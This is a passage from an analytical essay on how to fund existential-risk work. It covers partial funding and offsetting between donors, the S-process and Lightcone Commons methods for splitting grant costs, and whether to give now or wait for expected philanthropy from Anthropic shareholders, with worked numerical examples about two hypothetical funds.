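2. It added up all the gaps that looked much better than giving cash to very poor people and that would also suit individual donors. These were the first eight gaps on its priority list and half of the ninth. Good Ventures would pay 50% of this total.
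3. It recommended the larger of the two amounts.

The recommendation was about $44.4 million, so the total in the second step must have been about $88.8 million:

max(24.9, 0.5 × 88.8) = 44.4

The money went to the gaps in order of priority until it ran out. The staff would have lowered the 50% figure if Good Ventures' giving for the year had looked likely to exceed 5% of its available capital, but it didn't. They had no strong argument for 50% over, say, 60%. They liked 50% partly because nobody could suspect them of working backwards from a forecast of individual gifts.

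The policy lasted one year. From 2016, Good Ventures gave according to a budget it set with Open Philanthropy, based on its giving as a whole and no longer on the size of the charities' funding gaps. Such a budget reassures small donors that their gifts won't shrink the total, but GiveWell can still move the budget towards one charity when donors favour another.

Matching is still used in existential-risk funding. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began offering pledges that pay out only when a group raises outside money, at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars for each dollar raised. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), these pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended that year. Opting for a pledge also raised an applicant's ranking, because the algorithm counted the outside money the applicant would have to raise.

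A pledge gives donors an extra incentive only if the funder would do something else with unclaimed money. If the funder would give the group the same amount next year anyway, the match mostly changes when the group gets the money. A donor who hears that a gift to one of Birch's grantees will be tripled should ask what happened to the money the last time a group failed to claim a pledge.

### Hoffman's objections to splitting

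The blogger Ben Hoffman thought Good Ventures should either pay in full or explain itself better. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, he objected to treating small donors as opponents who would exploit a generous funder, when they hadn't yet done so. He also argued that if a fair share depends on wealth, Good Ventures should have paid more than 80%. With $88.8 million in funding gaps, that would have been at least $71 million, about $27 million more than GiveWell recommended.

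Hoffman's most serious charge was that partial funding misled people. A donor who saw Good Ventures supporting a charity that was still short of money would naturally conclude that money was scarce, when in fact a foundation planning to give away billions had decided to leave the gap open. He proposed offering refunds to anyone who felt misled.

Karnofsky replied that GiveWell expected individual giving to grow, but more slowly if Good Ventures always paid in full. He thought half was a reasonable guess at a fair share in the long run, even if it was too low for that year. He conceded that Good Ventures' own dollars would have done slightly more good under full funding, but he guessed that individual donors would then have given to less effective places, and that this loss would have been larger than the gain.

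So the two disagreed mainly about what the individual donors would otherwise have done with their money. If most of them would have followed GiveWell to its next recommendation, full funding would have done very little harm. It might even have encouraged some to look for charities that Good Ventures had missed. If they would have given to an average charity or spent the money on themselves, Karnofsky was right to split. He said that GiveWell had a good idea of what most of these donors would otherwise do, but he published no figures. His answer also doesn't really address the charge about scarcity. GiveWell had explained its policy openly, which helps, although many donors must have seen the gap without reading the explanation.

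Hoffman also complained that several people he knew of had held back from investigating a promising group because they didn't want to intrude on Open Philanthropy's work. In those cases the anchor crowded out research as well as money. This complaint matters more for a fund like Alder. Hoffman asked Open Philanthropy to publish lists of the investigations it had planned, started or abandoned, and of the areas where it thought money wasn't the main constraint. Alder's managers could use such lists to work out which of Birch's grantees the anchor is likely to fund.

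### The economists' version

Economists have studied offsetting for decades. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) showed that when individuals voluntarily pay for a single public good, moving income from one of them to another doesn't change the total they provide. A public good here is anything that benefits people whether or not they paid for it, as a lower risk of extinction would.

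For example, suppose Alice and Bob each have $60,000, and each wants to keep as much as the charity receives in total. They give $20,000 each, so the charity gets $40,000 and each keeps $40,000. If $10,000 is then moved from Alice to Bob, she cuts her gift to $10,000 and he raises his to $30,000. The charity still gets $40,000, and each still keeps $40,000.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, explain that this holds only if the same people still give after the redistribution. If we move $30,000 from Alice to Bob, she has only $30,000 left, which is less than she wants to keep, so she stops giving. Bob now has $90,000 and gives half of it, so the charity gets $45,000 and the result no longer holds.

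A gift from a newcomer differs from a redistribution, because it adds money that neither Alice nor Bob had. Suppose that they have their original $60,000 each and a stranger gives the charity $10,000. Alice and Bob each cut their gifts by about $3,300, so the total rises from $40,000 to about $43,300, and two thirds of the stranger's gift is offset. With n donors like them instead of two, the share offset is

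n ÷ (n + 1)

With nine such donors it is already 90%. A donor joining a crowd of attentive givers would add very little to the charity's total.

Real donors aren't that attentive, and many care about their own part in a project as well as the total given. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory test of Warr's theorem in which the experimenters unexpectedly moved income between members of a group. The groups' totals stayed the same, as the theorem predicts, but individuals tended to adjust their contributions by less than it predicts. In a redistribution these errors can cancel out, because some people give too much and others too little. But after a new gift, all the other donors have a reason to cut back, so if they cut back too little, they offset less of the gift than the model predicts.

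Uncertainty about other donors makes the prediction weaker still. Barbieri and Malueg show that when donors have private information, they may offset part of a contribution, all of it, or more than its full amount. Alder's managers therefore can't predict from theory alone how much of a gift to Birch other donors will offset.

Reducing existential risk also involves several public goods in practice, since funders choose among AI, biosecurity and nuclear work and disagree about which matters most. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) found that voluntary giving to several public goods usually produces too little in total and the wrong mix. In Warr's model, a donor who gives less keeps the money, but a foundation normally uses it for another grant, so the comparison needs to include the value of that grant.

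### Putting offsetting into the comparison

Let f be the share of a gift that other funders offset, and v_next the value of what they do with the money this frees. The gift is then worth

(1 − f) × v_alt + f × v_next

Suppose the anchor already supports some of Birch's grantees, and cuts its own grants by 50 cents for every dollar they get through Birch. It spends the savings on something that Alder's managers value at 4 units per $1,000. Using the original figure of 9 for Birch, the gift is worth

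0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5

A $100,000 gift to Birch now buys 650 units, compared with 600 at Alder. Birch is still the better choice, but its advantage has shrunk from 300 units to 50. If f were above 0.6, the donor would do better to stay with Alder. If Birch's next grant is worth 8, as the managers concluded after the two funds scored each other's applications, the gift is worth 6, the same as at Alder, and there is no reason to redirect it.

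Offsetting isn't always bad for the donor. The donor would lose nothing if the freed money paid for something worth 9, and would gain if it paid for something worth 12. v_next is the value of the other funder's marginal grant, judged by the donor's values, so a donor who trusts the anchor's judgement may not mind much if the anchor offsets the gift.

Before the Emerging Challenges Fund closed, the FAQ in Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* told donors that the fund's grants would in many cases lead major funders to give less to the same organisations. It called this a good thing because those funders could then support other projects meant to protect the long-term future. It added that donors whose values differ from those of the major funders might disagree, and suggested they look through Open Philanthropy's grants to find out.

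That was unusually candid for a page asking for donations, and the warning about values probably got less attention than it deserves. Suppose a donor who cares only about nuclear war gives to a nuclear group through Birch, and a larger funder responds by moving half the amount to AI safety. By the donor's own values, v_next is zero. The gift is then worth 4.5, less than a nuclear grant worth 6 that nobody else would have funded.

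The same fund also shows how to reduce offsetting. Its managers preferred projects that would benefit from having many funders. In 2024 they gave more than half the fund's money to civil society organisations invited to help draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, partly because these groups needed to be credibly independent of any one interest. A single large funder can't replace that kind of money. Offsetting is even negative for the grantees that limit Good Ventures' share of their budget, since outside gifts let it give more. With f = −1, a grant worth 9 gives

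2 × 9 − 4 = 14

units per $1,000, if Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something worth 4.

Managers should apply the same correction to their own fund. If the anchor would also offset half of any gift to Alder's second fellowship cohort, and again spend the savings on something worth 4, the cohort's value falls from 6 to 5. Birch is then ahead by 1.5 units per $1,000 rather than 0.5. If f is below 1 and both funds have the same f and v_next, offsetting narrows the gap but never reverses it. Offsetting matters most when one fund mostly supports well-known organisations and the other supports people nobody else has considered.

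Managers could start estimating f by asking the large funder what it would do if a certain grantee received $100,000 from someone else. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round wrote that in many cases Good Ventures is happy for flexible funders to avoid the organisations it funds in full and to support good projects that it leaves alone for other reasons. So f is probably close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. Alder's managers could sort Birch's next ten grants this way in an afternoon. The average would be crude, but much better than assuming that f is zero.

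### The S-process with two evaluators

Alice and Bob could also use an algorithm to work out who pays for what, based on their preferences. The S-process does roughly this for people who evaluate grants, though the funders always have the final say. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and two others developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

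Suppose a funder has $60,000 to give and asks two evaluators, Carla and Dev, to assess two applicants, Fern and Gorse. For each applicant, each evaluator estimates how much good the first dollar would do and how much money the applicant could receive before another dollar would do no good. Evaluators can draw a curve between those two points to show how the value of each additional dollar falls, but Carla and Dev both use straight lines.

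| | First dollar to Fern | Fern's value reaches zero at | First dollar to Gorse | Gorse's value reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10 | $100,000 | 4 | $40,000 |
| Dev | 9 | $90,000 | 7 | $70,000 |

Each of the four values falls by 1 for every $10,000 its applicant receives, whoever gives it. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much to trust each one's choices as that evaluator's share of the money grows. Here the funder trusts them equally, so they take turns giving $10,000 to the applicant with the higher value on the curves of the evaluator whose turn it is. Real rounds use much smaller steps, typically $1,000.

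| Turn | Evaluator | Value of more money for Fern | Value of more money for Gorse | The $10,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carla | 10 | 4 | Fern |
| 2 | Dev | 8 | 7 | Fern |
| 3 | Carla | 8 | 4 | Fern |
| 4 | Dev | 6 | 7 | Gorse |
| 5 | Carla | 7 | 3 | Fern |
| 6 | Dev | 5 | 6 | Gorse |

Fern ends up with $40,000 and Gorse with $20,000. Dev initially preferred Fern but spent most of his share on Gorse because Carla was already funding Fern. This is offsetting again, but now everyone can see it, and the freed money goes directly to Dev's next choice.

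The algorithm never compares Carla's numbers with Dev's, so she could multiply all of hers by a hundred without changing the result. The evaluators therefore don't need a common unit of good, which Alder and Birch struggled to find.

The process also gives a different result from averaging. If Carla and Dev had averaged their curves and spent the $60,000 together, Fern would have received $50,000 and Gorse only $10,000. Gorse does better in the S-process because one evaluator likes it a lot. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this, and says the system generally favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. But one enthusiast can also fund a project that everyone else considers harmful. In the 2024 round, recommenders could publicly disown such a grant, but that didn't stop it.

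In this example, Dev would lose slightly by hiding his interest in Fern. If he claims that Fern is worthless, Fern and Gorse each get $30,000. Adding up the value of every step on Dev's true curves then gives 42, compared with 43 when he is honest. His lie can't make Carla give more to Fern, because she was already giving it all her money.

The algorithm meant to solve Alice and Bob's dilemma reproduces it, because an evaluator can gain by lying when the other evaluator has money to move. Suppose Fern can use only $20,000, in two steps of $10,000, and both evaluators value each step at 10. Carla also values each step for Gorse at 5, while Dev places no value on Gorse but values each step for a third applicant, Heath, at 5. The evaluators have $40,000 between them. If both are honest, they split Fern's costs and have $10,000 each left, which goes to Gorse and Heath. Dev values the result at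 25. If Dev claims that Fern is worth only 4, Carla pays for all of Fern, Heath gets $20,000 and Gorse gets nothing, which raises Dev's total to 30.

In practice, evaluators read one another's notes and spend hours discussing the applicants, so Dev would find it awkward to praise Fern in a meeting and then score it below Heath. The funder can also give him less money to allocate. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been a recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can play honestly and get good results, and that those who try to game the process inevitably make it obvious. He is a paid evaluator on the new platform, but he has also seen more of these rounds than almost anyone.

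Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than deliberate lies, and a curve that reaches zero too early limits a grant just as much in either case. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that in the 2026 round, one experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender raised the limit for some applicants after another recommender disagreed. A participant who may have been the first recommender replied that the numbers had made more sense in context.

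### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Lightcone Commons comes much closer to the original dilemma because it runs the S-process for several funders at once. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that each funder submits a "funding order", a list of what they would pay for first, second and so on. A funder can list projects directly, or list evaluators and use their funding orders. When two funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets.

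Suppose Alder, with $1 million, joins a funder with $9 million, and both want a research group to have $100,000. Alder pays $10,000 and the larger funder pays $90,000. If Alder thinks the group should have $150,000, it pays the last $50,000 alone, for a total of $60,000. Without Alder, the larger funder would have paid the full $100,000, so Alder's $60,000 raises the group's income by $50,000 and saves the larger funder the other $10,000, one sixth of what Alder gave.

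By default, participants can see one another's funding orders, so Alder's managers can look up what the $10,000 will pay for next instead of guessing v_next, at least for money inside the round. They can also simulate the outcome on the platform before they commit any money.

This rule would have settled the SCI case almost exactly as Barry suggested. If we treat GiveWell's $3.3 million and the donor's $1 million as the two budgets, the donor would have paid about $767,000 of the $3.3 million that both sides wanted SCI to have. The remaining $233,000 would have been added to that, for a total of $6.53 million. The increase would have been smaller than the $500,000 GiveWell agreed to, but nobody would have had to negotiate it.

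The platform also makes waiting less useful. Whenever one funder changes a budget or funding order, all the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves their final grants. Funders then have two months to pay, and anyone who doesn't is barred from future rounds. Alice therefore can't make a quiet last-minute change after Bob has committed his money.

Projects that need money sooner can get it from "direct grantors", people with a budget for quick grants on their own judgement. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back to the grantor. The project gets its money months earlier, and because the early gift is deliberately offset in full, the grantor can reuse the budget instead of losing out to funders who waited.

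All this costs 5% on top of the grants, 2% for the evaluators and 3% for the platform, although large funders pay less. At the full rate, a grant worth 9 units per $1,000 is worth about 8.6 after Alder pays the fees. The fees seem worth paying to avoid a mistake about offsetting that could lose 2 or 3 units, and the managers would also get access to other funders' applications.

Funders can still misstate their preferences. If Alder leaves the research group off its list, the larger funder pays the whole $100,000 and Alder saves $10,000. The larger funder can see Alder's list but not what Alder's managers really think. Still, Alder's managers would be foolish to risk their reputation for honesty over $10,000. The larger funder has more to gain by hiding its interest in the group, but that would leave the group $90,000 short if Alder didn't step in.

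A subtler problem with splitting by budget is that it counts only the money a funder brings to the round. In the tentative list for the first round, Tallinn had $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million, so Tallinn would pay about twice as much as Moskovitz towards any project they both wanted, even though Moskovitz gives far more in total. Under a rule based on total giving, Moskovitz would pay more, but the platform has no way to enforce such a rule.

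Tallinn also made his $10 million conditional on another $10 million from other funders, which is a form of matching. The other pledges on the tentative list already came to about $14 million, so one more donor would probably not have affected whether the condition was met. If the other pledges had fallen short of $10 million, the condition could have given new donors a strong reason to join.

The most important offsetting happens outside the round. Good Ventures can still give a smaller renewal to a group that did well on the platform, and the funding orders wouldn't show it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has had the same problem. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that its recommenders pay too little attention to what Good Ventures will do, partly because the software doesn't draw their attention to it and partly because nobody trains them to consider it. Even if Alder and Birch both joined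 Lightcone Commons and split every shared grant fairly, their managers would still have to ask Coefficient which of those grants it had been planning to make.

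## Give now, hold, or tell donors to wait

Coefficient's staff can tell Alder's managers which grants they were planning to make, but nobody can yet tell them what the founders and employees of the AI company Anthropic will fund. These people may soon have far more to give than all the current funders of existential-risk work combined. If much of that money reaches Alder's field, a gift held for a year will do less good than one made now. If the money never comes, managers who spent everything early will wish they had saved some.

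### The money behind Anthropic's shares

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KQED.

Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, to a Public Benefit Fund. It will own the fund outright, so it can give money to charities or directly to people (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). The company has ruled out using these shares for lobbying or political giving. It has named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use, and it expects to keep much of its safety research in-house, so independent groups working on existential risk may receive little of the $75 billion.

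The company's 5,300 employees are a third source. Anthropic matches their gifts of shares with more shares. It offered early hires three shares for every one given, so an early employee who gave $1 million would have sent $4 million to charity. Roughly half the staff take part in matching, but many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

All these sums depend on the share price. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion. The table shows what the pledge and the fund would be worth at three share prices.

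| Share price | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Half the offer price | $56 billion | $38 billion |
| Offer price | $112 billion | $75 billion |
| 50% above the offer price | $168 billion | $113 billion |

A 10% move in the price changes the value of the founders' pledge by $11.2 billion, about six times what Manifund expects everyone to give for AI safety in 2026.

Only part of this money will go to existential risk. The informal estimate from mid-2026 that put this year's giving at $1.6 billion also includes a guess at that part. Its author supposed that founders own 10% of the company and will spend 17% of their stake on good AI safety work, that employees own 24% and will spend 14%, and that investors own 66%, of which AI safety philanthropists hold a twentieth and will spend 70% of it well:

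0.10 × 0.17 + 0.24 × 0.14 + 0.66 × 0.05 × 0.70 ≈ 7%

At the offer price, 7% of Anthropic is worth $105 billion, enough to sustain AI safety giving at its 2026 level for more than 50 years. The author called these figures quick guesses and told readers not to defer to them.

There are good reasons to expect less money, or at least to expect it later. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few tech executives have managed to "empty the safe", and one of the first gifts to make the news will go to a US government savings programme for children. But Adam Nash, who runs a company that holds charitable money for donors, expects younger AI workers to give faster than earlier generations did. Even a small share of the money would be enough to change the field. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the leading US AI firms could add at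 least $37 billion a year in intended giving, and 5% of that would match everything Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026.

### The case for giving early

A year before the listing, Jeff Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that donors with similar values to Anthropic's staff should give more before the staff could sell their shares. He usually gives 50% and was thinking of dipping into savings to give more. He regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

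In Kaufman's example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all this year or half each year, so the choice is when to give the second $100,000. It would raise this year's funding by 9% but next year's by only 1%.

If returns are logarithmic, the second $100,000 adds

ln(1.2 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 0.087 this year, or ln(10.1 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.010 next year

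so it does about 8.7 times as much good now. To make up for this, the donor would have to invest the $100,000 and turn it into about $909,000 within a year. On the flatter curve from the Centre for Effective Altruism, giving now is 4.6 times as good, and on the still flatter one for GiveWell it's 2.3 times as good. Giving early wins on any of these curves, as long as the money really does arrive next year.

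When a reader asked how close to logarithmic the returns were, Kaufman replied that his argument depended less on diminishing returns than on the value of smooth growth. A charity that goes from $1.2 million to $10 million in a year has to grow 8.3-fold, while one that goes from $1.1 million to $10.1 million has to grow 9.2-fold. Both would be very hard, but the first charity can hire a manager or two before the larger budget arrives. He had learned how long this takes while running a project called the NAO.

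Suppose that an early $100,000 makes next year's $10 million just 1% more productive. The marginal dollar on the Centre's curve is worth only 30% of the average one, so a 1% gain across the whole budget does as much good as another $340,000 next year. This is a better argument than the one from falling returns, but it applies only to charities that will grow, which excludes any that Anthropic's donors never notice.

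Some commenters doubted the money would come at all. Michael Dickens put the chance of Anthropic listing by the end of 2028 at 30%, and the forecasting market Kaufman cited had a median date of June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months before that median date, at about five times the $300 billion valuation Kaufman had in mind. Nick Laing thought most people who become rich find reasons to keep money they once meant to give away, and that doubt is still unresolved.

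Vasco Grilo raised an objection that is harder to answer. If large funders expected the new money, they should already have moved their own spending into the years before it arrives, so the value of a dollar should not suddenly drop when it does. This objection was weak in December 2025, because most large funders had not moved their spending. Since then, Coefficient has more than doubled its AI spending. If other donors now give Kaufman's charity $5 million this year, and still give $10 million next year, the second $100,000 does only about twice as much good this year as it would next year. The case for giving early is therefore weaker at the end of 2026 than when Kaufman made it, even though the new money is much more certain.

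### Coefficient's bet on the same money

Coefficient Giving's two reasons for spending faster on global health, given in July 2026, closely match Kaufman's. Spending more evenly from year to year means each year's best grants get money, and grantees need time to grow.

Coefficient gave two more reasons to spend faster. Its leaders think that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for aid, so a fixed amount of aid money should be spent sooner. Good Ventures has also long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient now defers to that preference more because it expects more money later.

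The AI argument works differently for existential risk. Money held for bednets loses value if AI makes poor countries rich, but money held for AI safety loses nearly all its value if a catastrophe happens before it is spent. A donor who expects the most dangerous period within five years should therefore treat giving to AI safety as more urgent than giving to bednets. The answer is less clear for nuclear or biological risk, because those dangers may get worse as AI improves, which could make the money more useful later.

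Coefficient warned that much of the expected funding depends on "extremely volatile assets" and will quite possibly never appear. Under its plan, an organisation that triples its staff in 2027 because it expects richer donors may have to lay people off in 2028 if the money doesn't come. Unlike a large funder, Alder can't cover a bad year for the groups it encouraged to grow, so its managers should prefer early grants that still make sense without a second one, such as those that produce a finished study or a working screening tool.

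### The case for holding

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the boldest recent argument for waiting in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode from July 2026. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress becomes much faster than people are used to. They argue that a philanthropist who expects one should also expect very high returns from investing in AI, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum. The philanthropist could then use the money to hire AI workers, which would remove the shortage of good people that makes it hard to spend large sums well today.

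MacAskill and Davidson call their ideas early-stage research and raise several objections to them. New money may crowd out the donor's, the donor's values may drift, and some kinds of learning may take real-world time that no amount of AI labour can shorten. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, which makes sense because someone with $10,000, unlike someone with $10 billion, won't run out of excellent grants this year.

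In a draft that Manifund saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), written for Manifund, suggests more like 30–50%, mainly because the other donors who believe in transformative AI already hold AI shares. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year could provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the $1 billion to grow to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share will be only 1%.

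This reply is strong because, on a logarithmic curve, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, so a donor whose money grows only as fast as everyone else's gains nothing by waiting. To gain by waiting, a donor would have to earn higher returns than other donors or later find a use for the money that doesn't exist now.

Manifund has an interest here because it moves donors' money to new projects and would like to move more. Carol N even suggests giving it $100 million to see what happens. But neither the point about other people's shares nor her point about learning depends on that interest. She argues that funders learn by making grants and checking the results, so a foundation that gives nothing until 2029 will be inexperienced when it most needs skill.

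Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the comments, was much harsher. He argued that once the explosion starts, humanity will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of funding. Carol N answered that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are. On that view, money spent then could still improve the future a great deal, even if it came too late to prevent extinction. Donors who give to Alder to reduce the risk of extinction should find this reply less persuasive, although the definition of existential risk also includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

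### Saving up to buy computing power

The mid-2026 estimate proposes using late money to buy computing power during an intelligence explosion, to run AI systems that do safety research, along with their experiments. It tentatively suggests that this could absorb tens of billions of dollars in today's money, whereas AI safety nonprofits could use only about $7 billion between now and superintelligence. If $100 billion is coming, most of it would have no other use.

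This looks like an argument for holding, but the author's own figures favour giving now. They measure value in millionths of the good done by preventing an AI takeover:

| Use of $1 million | Value |
|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofits now | 1.5 |
| Computing power later, with average investing | 0.4 |
| Computing power later, with better investing | perhaps 1 |

The next $1 million does about four times as much good now as it would if a typical donor saved it to buy computing power later, and about 1.5 times as much as it would if the donor invested it well. The author concluded that the field was spending too little. Saving makes sense only for the part of a very large fortune that would do no more good if granted today, and a fund of Alder's size is far too small to reach that point. Philanthropists also may not be able to buy computing power at the crucial time, when AI companies and governments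 will want it too.

The figure for "better investing" is the most doubtful. The author thought that a donor who invested very aggressively and paid no tax could multiply their share of the world's wealth by 400 before superintelligence arrives, but called the figure unstable. One commenter replied that borrowing to invest raises the chance of losing everything if events differ only slightly from what the investor expects.

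SALP, one of the two hedge funds the author held up as examples, then took heavy losses. On the forum LessWrong, one participant estimated that SALP had lost nearly everything it had not invested in Anthropic. Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for philanthropists, disagreed and gave an admittedly arbitrary example in which SALP's other holdings tripled in the first half of 2026 and then fell to 15% of their peak. Even then, someone who had held them since January would have lost 55%.

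Stein-Perlman also argues that most Anthropic shares meant for this kind of philanthropy should be sold as soon as possible and the proceeds reinvested elsewhere. This is sensible whatever the outlook for Anthropic, because a fall in AI shares would hurt many funders at once.

### Work the new donors may avoid

One reader of the mid-2026 estimate objected that Anthropic's shareholders overwhelmingly think building more capable AI is acceptable, and expected most of their donations to fund inoffensive safety research of the kind AI companies already do. The reader thought the most valuable work was trying to pause AI development, and did not expect the largest Anthropic donors to fund it.

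Another reader answered that Anthropic's leaders may want slightly slower progress. The company has written that it would be good to have the option to slow or pause, and that it would probably do so if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. The first reader still thought that people who are optimistic about solving the technical problem will tend to fund technical research. David Manheim had similarly written in a comment on Kaufman's post that the listing probably wouldn't help advocates of a pause but might bring a lot of money for research on how AI models work internally.

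Nobody yet knows how these donors will give, and 5,300 employees won't all agree. But the objection is plausible, and Anthropic's ban on political giving from its Public Benefit Fund supports it. The objection also affects when to give. Donors to technical research should give soon, because other people's money will probably lower the value of the next dollar. That reason doesn't apply to donors to pause campaigns, which may be just as short of money in 2028, though these donors may still want to give soon because laws passed in 2027 could be hard to reverse.

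Alder's managers could mark which applications an Anthropic employee would probably be glad to fund a year from now. The second fellowship cohort is almost certainly one of them, but the nuclear hotlines study probably isn't. A dollar saved for the next study like it should therefore keep more of its value.

### What the models of patience assumed

The general case for waiting is much older than the AI boom. The economist Philip Trammell set it out in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on "patient philanthropy" by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020). Invested at 5% a year, $1,000 becomes more than $125,000 in a century. Later philanthropists will also know more than we do, just as donors in 1820 didn't know about germs or bednets. And since the future may be very long, now is probably not when money can do the most good.

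Trammell was considering a timescale of centuries, and he did not think even COVID-19 was a good reason for patient donors to start spending, because most of its damage would be over in a few years and governments were keen to pay. His third argument has weakened the most since 2020. Most donors to AI safety think the present is unusually important, as does anyone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years. The argument from investment returns has held up better, though Carol N's objection applies to it whenever other donors own the same shares.

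*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) points out that a philanthropist who isn't a cause's only funder has to consider how their spending schedule changes everyone else's. In the simplest cases in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), impatient funders pay for everything early and patient ones pay for everything later. The impatient funders gain by moving first, since they can spend on the early years they care about and leave the rest to others. A patient funder benefits most from acting patiently when its share of the total money is smallest.

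That last result seems to contradict MacAskill and Davidson, who think small donors have less reason to wait, but the two arguments start from different assumptions. Trammell's small funder cares more than other funders about the distant future and would consider it underfunded. In AI safety today, the shortage is expected now, and many people with money for later can't spend it sooner even if they want to. For example, rules on selling shares will keep many Anthropic employees from giving that money until spring 2027.

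A 2022 model of AI safety spending treated all the field's money as belonging to one funder, who divides spending each year between research and influence over AI companies, invests the rest, and tries to maximise the chance that advanced AI goes well. The best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year, depending mainly on how soon advanced AI would arrive and how hard safety was. The model's builders estimated that the field was spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best plan did between 5% and 15% better than spending only what the investments earned, which is a modest gain for such a large change.

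An economist who reviewed the model thought it was broadly the right approach for someone who controlled the whole field's budget, but found errors large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One result seemed to depend on whether the user counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars. The model's builders replied that their main results did not rely on that part.

Events have overtaken several of its other assumptions:

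- More than half of the $32 billion it counted as the wider community's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed a month after the builders looked up the figure.
- It assumed that money grows smoothly in proportion to what the field already has. The Anthropic money would arrive in a lump from new donors, a case the builders admitted their model handled poorly.
- It assumed that returns to spending fall off in the same way every year. AI workers, if they arrive, could make a large budget much easier to spend.

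The first change means the model overstated the field's wealth in 2022, but the second probably means it greatly understated the money available by 2027. With a budget ten times as large, the model's best plan was to spend at a much higher rate. If the $105 billion guess is right, the field now spends less than 2% of its likely money each year, about the same as in 2022. Applying the model's range of spending rates to that sum would mean spending $5 billion to $37 billion a year, and nobody has found projects on that scale yet.

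FTX's collapse can also count as evidence for patience. A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thought that if people had listened to Trammell, they might have saved much of the FTX money and things could have gone quite differently. But saving FTX's grants would not have protected them from legal recovery. Savings held by donors with no connection to the exchange would have helped instead, because those donors could have stepped in after the crash.

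### A year in Alder's account

Suppose a donor is about to give Alder $100,000, but the managers have used up the 100 hours they had for evaluating applications. They won't get to the second fellowship cohort until next year, so they have to hold the money for twelve months. By then its value will depend on what other donors do.

The managers see two possibilities. They think there is an 80% chance that AI wealth doubles the funding for their kind of work, which on a logarithmic curve halves the value of the next dollar from 6 units per $1,000 to 3. They give a 20% chance to a crash that cuts funding by a third and raises the value to 9. The expected value of the held gift is

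0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2

so a year's delay costs 30%. If the managers had first worked out the average level of funding and then applied the curve, they would have got about 3.5, which is too low because it ignores how useful a saved dollar becomes after a crash. With even odds of a boom and a crash, the held gift would be worth 6 and the delay would cost nothing. This calculation assumes that Alder keeps the money in cash. If it held AI shares, the gift would shrink in exactly the case where it was most needed.

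With offsetting, $1,000 given to Birch is worth 6.5 units, so the $100,000 would buy 650 units there. At Alder it would buy 420, down from 600 without the delay. Redirecting the gift is now right if more than 65% of it reaches Birch, compared with 92% before. But the managers also need to ask when Birch would spend the money. If Birch's staff are just as busy and the delay would also reduce the gift's value by 30%, Birch would produce only about 4.6 units per $1,000 and lose nearly all of its new advantage over Alder.

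Alder could also shorten the delay by hiring a trusted outsider to evaluate grants. At Michael Aird's rate of an hour for every $10,000, evaluating $100,000 of grants would take about ten hours. If the outsider charged $100 an hour, this would cost $1,000 and save most of the 180 units that Alder loses by waiting. The hard part is finding an outsider whose judgement the managers wouldn't have to check.

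Telling the donor to wait does no better if the donor will give to Alder next year anyway. To match a gift to Birch today, the donor would have to earn a 55% return in the meantime. Waiting helps when the donor is willing to choose again later. Suppose a nuclear fund's next dollar will be worth 6 whatever happens to AI wealth. After a boom the donor can give to that fund, and after a crash to Alder:

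0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

That is slightly better than giving to Birch now. But a 2% chance that the donor never gives would cancel the advantage, and the real chance is surely higher. If Alder's managers advise a donor to wait, they should at least agree on a date to decide. They could choose the summer of 2027, when Anthropic's employees will have had a few months to give and some of their grants may be public.

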